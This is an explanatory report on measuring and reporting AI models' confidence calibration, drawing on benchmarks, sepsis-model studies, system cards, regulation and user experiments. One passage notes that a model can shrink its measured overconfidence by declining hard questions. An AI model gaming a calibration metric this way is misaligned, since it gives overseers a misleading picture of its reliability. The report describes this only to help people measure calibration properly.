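A settlement rule must also state how many attempts have to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the *n* answers to a question are right, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*, then

chance of success on one try = c / n

chance of at least one success in four tries = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)

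chance of success on all four tries = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

With five right answers out of six, the chance of success on one try is 83%, the chance of at least one success is 100%, and the chance of four successes in a row is 33%. A confidence of 83% would be exactly right for the first, 17 points too low for the second, and 50 points too high for the third.

The strictest measure multiplies the chance of four successes across the four questions in a family, so it requires 16 right answers. These are the results for four of the models:

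| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence. If Claude Opus 5.5 had stated 91% confidence every time, it would have been well calibrated for single answers but overconfident by 28 points for a job that needs all 16 answers to be right.

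A developer can't simply convert confidence in a single try into confidence in repeated tries. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 tries right only 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). The actual figure is 80.5%, because its errors cluster on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A developer who needs a model to succeed on every try therefore has to ask for confidence that every try will succeed, and check it against how often that happens.

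### Related cases and exposure in training

Related predictions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the record must link them. Among the top 12 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, results on questions in the same family had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. With four questions per family and a correlation of ρ, the 544 questions are worth about

544 / (1 + 3ρ)

unrelated questions, or between 340 and 430. Kelly and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families in their bootstrap.

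Agents can also carry one mistake through several tasks. In the physics test, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread to the others. This explains much of its lower score with web search. A file that listed those problems as independent would count one mistake several times.

In hospitals, the number of predictions per patient varies widely. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Epic's model in four American health systems. The median patient received 93 predictions at the University of Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth in Ohio. At Michigan, AUROC was 0.82 with one result per hospital visit, but 0.75 when every prediction counted separately and the model had to predict sepsis within four hours. A single stay can contribute hundreds of rows, so a researcher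 needs the patient's identifier to calculate either figure properly.

The record should also give the date the answer became public and the end date of the model's training data, because a model may be confident only because it remembers the answer. Tests on past events have the same leakage problem. As far as Chandra and colleagues knew, the answers in the physics test were unpublished when the agents ran, but one solution appeared soon afterwards. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so the researchers could not rule out an earlier leak. The record should therefore name the AI services that received the question, as well as saying whether the answer was published.

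### When outcomes are missing

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence. Only 600 of them have a known outcome, and 540 of those succeed. The success rate is 90%, so calibration looks perfect. Whether it really is depends on the other 400:

| Success rate among the other 400 | Total successes | Overall success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 540 | 54% | 36 points |
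| 60% | 780 | 78% | 12 points |
| 90% | 900 | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 940 | 94% | −4 points |

If *s* is the share of predictions with a known outcome, and the success rates are a₁ for those and a₂ for the rest, then

overall success rate = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₂

If nothing is known about a₂, the overall rate could be anything from 54% to 94%. The width of that range, 40 points, equals the share of outcomes that are missing. Even a million predictions would not narrow it if 40% of the outcomes were still missing, and an ordinary confidence interval calculated from the 600 known outcomes does not account for the missing ones.

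Checking a random sample of the missing cases helps far more. If the developer settled 100 of the 400 and found 60 successes, the estimated overall rate would be 78%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The sample has to be random because the cases that are easiest to settle may differ from the rest. For example, engineers may run the tests only on patches that look promising.

Timing can bias the known outcomes too. Suppose 100 forecasts each give a 50% chance that an event will happen within a year, and 50 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 25 will have happened. The other 75 questions will still be open, because a question can resolve to no only at the deadline. Every question settled so far will have the answer yes, so the forecasts will look far too low even though they are accurate. Waiting until the deadline to score any of the forecasts avoids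 this bias.

Some outcomes are missing because researchers excluded them, sometimes for good reasons. Epic advises against using its sepsis scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at different health systems. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the rate of sepsis fell from 5.9% to 4.1%. A model that predicted 4.1% on average would have looked well calibrated on the remaining patients, although it understated the risk among all patients by almost a third. The same concern applies to Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles, 63% of which dropped out.

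The record needs separate codes for refusals and technical failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's score on the 16-answer measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting them this way is reasonable for measuring reliability, but a refusal often comes with no confidence to compare with an outcome. If the record gives the reason for each missing answer, researchers can calculate the result both with and without refusals.

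The record should also explain how its cases were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in early trials, whereas Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems for being solvable by agents. Accuracy and overconfidence measured on deliberately difficult cases can't show how accurate or overconfident a model is in ordinary use.

### Predictions that change their outcomes

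A doctor who sees a warning may act on it and so change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, so that 800 would have one without extra treatment. Because of the warning, doctors treat half of the patients, and the treatment prevents 60% of the cases among them. That prevents 240 cases (500 × 0.8 × 0.6) and leaves 560. If *q* is the original risk, *t* the share of patients treated because of the warning and *e* the share of cases the treatment prevents,

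observed rate = q(1 − t × e)

The observed rate is 56%, so the model looks overconfident by 24 points, even though its predictions were accurate when made. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example for septic shock and describes such a model as a victim of its own success. Recalibrating the model to 56% would be dangerous if doctors then treated fewer patients because the risk seemed lower.

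Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the size of this bias. When a model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that seemed correct was about 65% too low in relative terms, though the model itself had not changed. Their correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented:

corrected rate = observed rate + cases prevented / patients with an alert

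In the example, this is 56% + 240/1,000 = 80%. Nobody observes the prevented cases, so researchers have to estimate them from the treatment's effect. This requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who becomes ill, and researchers can't test whether they have left something out. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

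Withholding the predictions for some randomly chosen patients would give a direct answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it could put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. A silent test like Dutta and colleagues' avoids that risk because it takes place before doctors see any scores, but it can't detect later changes.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts that the patient will probably die. If the patient then dies, the forecast is counted as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm this way even if its measured performance stays good after deployment.

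In Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 hospital visits, doctors were receiving the model's sepsis alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ damage and a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, which tests for infection. An alert could prompt those orders and so cause the patient to be counted as a case, making the model look more accurate than it was.

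Wong and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from an older version. The second reason weakens the first, because comparing two periods that both had alerts can't show an effect that both models share. The rate could also have stayed stable because some alerts led to more recorded cases while others prevented real ones.

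The same thing happens with coding agents. If a company sends every patch with less than 50% confidence to an engineer, who repairs it before the tests run, the agent will look underconfident about those patches. This is easier to fix than in medicine, because the company can store the patch exactly as the agent left it and test that copy. The record should also note any action someone took because of the reported confidence.

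### A complete record for one coding prediction

The following imaginary record contains all these fields. In it, the agent has finished a patch for a calendar program and estimated the chance that it works.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Bug report 88, repeated events appear on the wrong day |
| Selection | Every bug report the project received in October 2026 |
| Related cases | Reports 85 and 91 concern the same file; this is the only attempt at report 88 |
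| Model and settings | Exact version identifier returned by the service; high reasoning effort; default temperature; limit of two hours |
| Prompt and tools | Full text stored; command line and project files, no web search; version of the agent software |
| Confidence | 85%, stated as a percentage after the patch was finished |
| Question asked | "What is the probability that this patch passes all the project's tests on the first run?" |
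| Time of confidence | 3 November 2026, 14:02 UTC, with a digital fingerprint of the patch |
| Settlement rule | Success if this exact patch passes all 212 tests in version 5 of the test suite on the first run; a time-out is a failure; rule fixed on 1 October |
| First outcome | Failure, 3 November, 14:31 UTC; 211 tests passed |
| Source and grader | Automatic test run; in an audit of earlier runs, 4 of 100 failures and 1 of 100 successes had the wrong label |
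| Correction | Changed to success on 5 November; a maintainer found that the failed test expected the wrong date; first label kept |
| Abstention or exclusion | None |
| Action taken on the confidence | None before the tests ran |
| Possible exposure | No public fix on 3 November; the model's training data end in June 2026 |

The correction changes the squared error of this prediction from 0.7225 to 0.0225. A reader who doubts the maintainer's decision can recalculate the result with the first label, because the record still contains it.

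Not every entry has to be public. A company may need to keep its code or its users' requests private, but it can still store them and let an auditor check the record.

### Existing standards for provenance and documentation

*Every Eval Ever*, a shared format for AI test results, comes closest to this list. Its public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. The format has sections for who produced a result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional file holds the individual prompts, the model's answers and the reference answers. Nobody can alter a record once the collection has accepted it, so corrections and retractions appear as separate entries. The two conflicting scores for the Llama model therefore both remain visible.

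Its uncertainty fields describe the precision of a score, such as a standard error, not a model's confidence in an answer. The optional file can store confidence, but a calibration record also needs separate times for the prediction and the outcome, a settlement rule with its own date, and a note of any action that could have changed the outcome. OpenEval also organises results by individual question, with an identifier, the contributor, the source benchmark and the time the data entered the collection, which can be long after the model answered.

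According to Batzner and colleagues, Datasheets for Datasets and Croissant document datasets, while Model Cards document models and their intended uses. These formats could supply the record's entries on training data and model version, but a description of a whole dataset doesn't give the history of each label in it.

General provenance standards can describe that history. The web standards organisation W3C publishes a model called PROV, which links things to the activities that produced them and the people or software responsible. For example, it could link a label to the grading that produced it and to Gemini 3.1 Pro as the software responsible. W3C warns that provenance is hard to express precisely for something that changes, such as the data behind a daily weather report. This is a reason to give a corrected label its own entry instead of overwriting the old one.

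OASIS, another standards organisation, is developing a format for describing the origin, movement and quality of data in general. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May to public review until 12 June. The committee's charter treats provenance and lineage as distinct but connected, so a company that uses the term "outcome lineage" should define it in its documentation.

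A calibration corpus must record the confidence and the settlement rule before the outcome is known, because anyone who fills them in afterward may be influenced by it. *Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results, which is sensible for a collection of scores.

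## How should overconfidence be reported, and how do people read the report?

Few users of an AI system will read a record with thousands of rows, so someone has to condense it into a report. A usable report gives the signed gap with its interval, the reliability curve, the results by field and difficulty, a measure of discrimination, and the share of questions the system declined. It also states how the testers asked for confidence, which version of the model they tested, and when.

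### A specimen report

This specimen uses the 100 imaginary answers from earlier. The fields, difficulty ratings, declined questions and dates are new.

> **Model F (version of 1 November 2026)** was tested on 3 November 2026 with 125 questions on history and arithmetic, all written after its training cutoff. Two teachers rated the difficulty of every question before the test. The model was prompted to give a short answer and then "the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your answer is correct". It declined 25 questions (20%) and answered 100. Its mean confidence was 81% and 72 answers were right, so it was overconfident by 9 points (95% interval 0 to 18). Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58, interval 0.47 to 0.70).

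| Answers | Number | Mean confidence | Share right | Signed gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 81% | 72% | +9 (0 to 18) |
| 95% confidence | 50 | 95% | 80% | +15 (6 to 28) |
| 75% confidence | 30 | 75% | 60% | +15 (0 to 33) |
| 55% confidence | 20 | 55% | 70% | −15 (−30 to 7) |
| History | 50 | 81% | 90% | −9 (−18 to 0) |
| Arithmetic | 50 | 81% | 54% | +27 (13 to 41) |
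| Easy questions | 60 | 82% | 82% | 0 (−10 to 10) |
| Hard questions | 40 | 80% | 57.5% | +22.5 (7 to 38) |

The rows for 95%, 75% and 55% confidence are the reliability curve in numbers.

The ECE of these answers is 0.15. A reader who saw only that figure might lower every confidence by 15 points. This would correct the 95% and 75% answers, but the 55% answers would drop to 40%, although 70% of them were right. Mean confidence would fall to 66%, so a model that was overconfident by 9 points would become underconfident by 6. On history, its underconfidence would grow from 9 points to 24.

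The overall signed gap would mislead someone who uses the model only for arithmetic, where its overconfidence is three times as large.

The abstention rate matters because a model can easily reduce the gap by declining hard questions. If the model had also declined the 40 hard questions, the gap on its remaining answers would have been zero, with no change in its confidence in any of them. But its abstention rate would have risen to 52% (65 of the 125 questions).

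### What developers' system cards report

A system card is a document that describes a developer's new model, including its abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic cover hallucination in their cards, while Google has faced criticism for not disclosing how often one of its models hallucinates.

The hallucinations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single section, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". No heading in the card's chapters on safety, health, alignment and monitoring mentions calibration. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same section on hallucinations. Flagged cases are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use, because users don't flag most correct answers.

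OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares predictions with outcomes, but the predictions are the company's own. Researchers took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and used software to label replies that broke OpenAI's content rules. They then forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the rule against harassment.

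To test the method, they simulated the older GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with its actual record. The simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, so if the method forecast 10 cases, there would usually be about 8 to 12. This is good evidence that the method works for a model already in use, but weaker evidence that it works for a new model, whose users may start asking different things.

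OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it had published in the GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed its simulation so much that the old estimates and the new measurements weren't comparable. Running the old and new methods side by side for one release would have kept the earlier forecasts testable. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future cards.

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration alongside truthfulness and non-deception, and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The summary names tests for invented facts, hallucinations about the model's input, false premises in questions, and giving in to pressure. Such tests can show whether a model declines to answer often enough, but not whether the answers it gives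 with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

In May 2026, Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticized Google's practice and contrasted the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish such safety measurements. When Mashable asked about the missing data, a Google spokesperson replied that the company trains its models to give objective, direct responses and that improving factuality is a continuing scientific effort. The criticism concerns an older model than Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and was updated by the company on 13 October. Artificial Analysis, an outside source, measured a 4% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon.

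Outside tests help only if readers see more than one number from them. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. An advertiser or a critic could truthfully report only the rank that suited their case.

Version and date matter because models change quickly. OpenAI published cards for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so a calibration figure from early July was two generations old by the end of the year. One release can also come in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September describes a single model that the company offers as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The two could decline different questions in the same test, which would change the abstention rate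 and the set of answers left to score.

The GPT-5.6 card shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. Calibration reports could show the signed gap the same way, so developers could see whether the extra reasoning they pay for also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

### What the EU's AI Act and TRIPOD+AI ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. It does not mention calibration or prescribe a metric. The provider of Model F could therefore report an accuracy of 72% without disclosing that the model's average confidence was 81%. Article 15 also requires the European Commission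 to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually cover calibration.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When providers must comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

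Medicine has more specific guidance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to specify how they measured performance and gives discrimination and calibration as examples. It asks them to report results with confidence intervals, including results for important patient subgroups, and to describe any recalibration. It also asks them to give the dates of the patient data and explain how they handled missing data.

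Most of the specimen report would satisfy that checklist. The checklist gives less guidance on how to ask for confidence, because a clinical model usually produces a risk score directly, whereas a chatbot's stated confidence depends on the prompt. It is a reporting guideline with no legal force, and it doesn't set a standard of quality, so a study can follow every item and still describe a badly calibrated model.

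### What do people think "85% confident" means?

Even an accurate report fails if readers misunderstand its figures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment. All participants were Americans who already used AI chatbots, and the data come from 2025.

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, disagreed about what a confidence percentage measures. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings within one interview.

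Only the first of these meanings fits the definition of calibration. A reader who takes "85%" in the last sense has no reason to check anything, although we should expect 15 of every 100 such answers to be wrong. A report could reduce the ambiguity by giving the system's track record next to its stated confidence, as in "of 50 answers with 95% confidence, 40 were right". Warren and colleagues also recommend explaining what a score represents and how the system arrived at it.

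In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% said that for health advice it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident. 77% said the same for legal advice, and 42% for role-playing and games. But when people checked an answer, they mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common methods. That people want this information but rarely ask for it is a reason to display confidence without waiting for a request.

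### Confidence labels and first impressions

Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Some screenshots also showed confidence as a label ("high" or "low"), a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a remark about whether sources agreed. Others showed only sources, or no indicator. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

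Among people who saw some form of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, but neither had much effect. One might have expected a reader who saw "30%" under an answer about a drug dose to doubt it far more.

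"High" and "low" labels led to slightly more initial trust than percentages did, by about 0.13 standard deviations, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. More trust is not necessarily better, because half of the experiment's conditions showed a wrong answer.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust or overall impression. Correctness had a very large effect on trust, of 1.9 standard deviations. This is partly to be expected, because readers who know whether an answer is right don't need the chatbot's confidence to judge it. That confidence could still help them judge the chatbot's next answer. But participants saw only one example, and the researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so participants couldn't learn whether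 the indicator was reliable.

Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more on average after answers given with high confidence (by 0.57 points out of 5) than after those given with low confidence (0.41). These averages include correct answers, after which trust rose. They conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and suggest that chatbots might do better to state confidence conservatively.

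The figures may have a simpler explanation. High confidence made first impressions more favourable, so trust could have fallen further and still ended at the same level. Deliberately understating confidence would also be miscalibration. It would lead people to check answers that don't need checking, and could teach them to ignore the warnings that matter.

Participants saw only screenshots, so they could not click on a source, and they made no decision that depended on the answer. The small effects may therefore underestimate how people respond to a warning when their own health or money is at stake.

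### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions. The table shows how often people declined when their accuracy had no consequences.

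| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: also asked for confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: same as 2, without confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The participant numbers for experiments 2 to 4 include people whom the researchers paid for accuracy. In all five experiments, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also reduced the share of correct answers, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups for which the researchers measured accuracy. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

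In Experiment 2, without AI or payment, participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, they rated it at 75.9 and got 10% right. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, their overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) rose from roughly 2 percentage points to 66, so people can evidently adopt an AI system's overconfidence.

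Payment helped a little. In experiment 3, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. They were reminded of the payment for right and wrong answers with every question. Under this rule, participants with AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, while those without it declined 41% and got 27% right. At these rates, participants would lose an average of about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

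Press coverage presented correct figures from different experiments as one result. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, the accuracy figures combine several experiments, and the confidence figures come from experiment 2, where only 17% of answers without AI were "I don't know". The 44% is also the highest of the five rates without AI.

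The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that they could separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. The design does this well, and the effect on declining to answer is too large and consistent to be chance. Trusting the advice may still have been reasonable, since participants couldn't have known how the questions were chosen, and a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is often better than a guess.

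For the same reason, the fall in accuracy is not an estimate of how AI affects people's accuracy in general. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Access to those models might have raised people's accuracy.

The grading may also have exaggerated the fall. One question asks what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted as correct. One of the AI's answers was a 2007 Fiat 500, so a participant who copied it would be marked wrong even though a guess of "a car" would be marked right.

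The experiments did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so they can't show whether advice that said "I'm only 30% sure" would have led people to answer "I don't know" more often. They also didn't include an AI that is usually right. People might decline to answer just as rarely with such a system, but this would harm them only on the few questions where the system is wrong and gives no sign of it.
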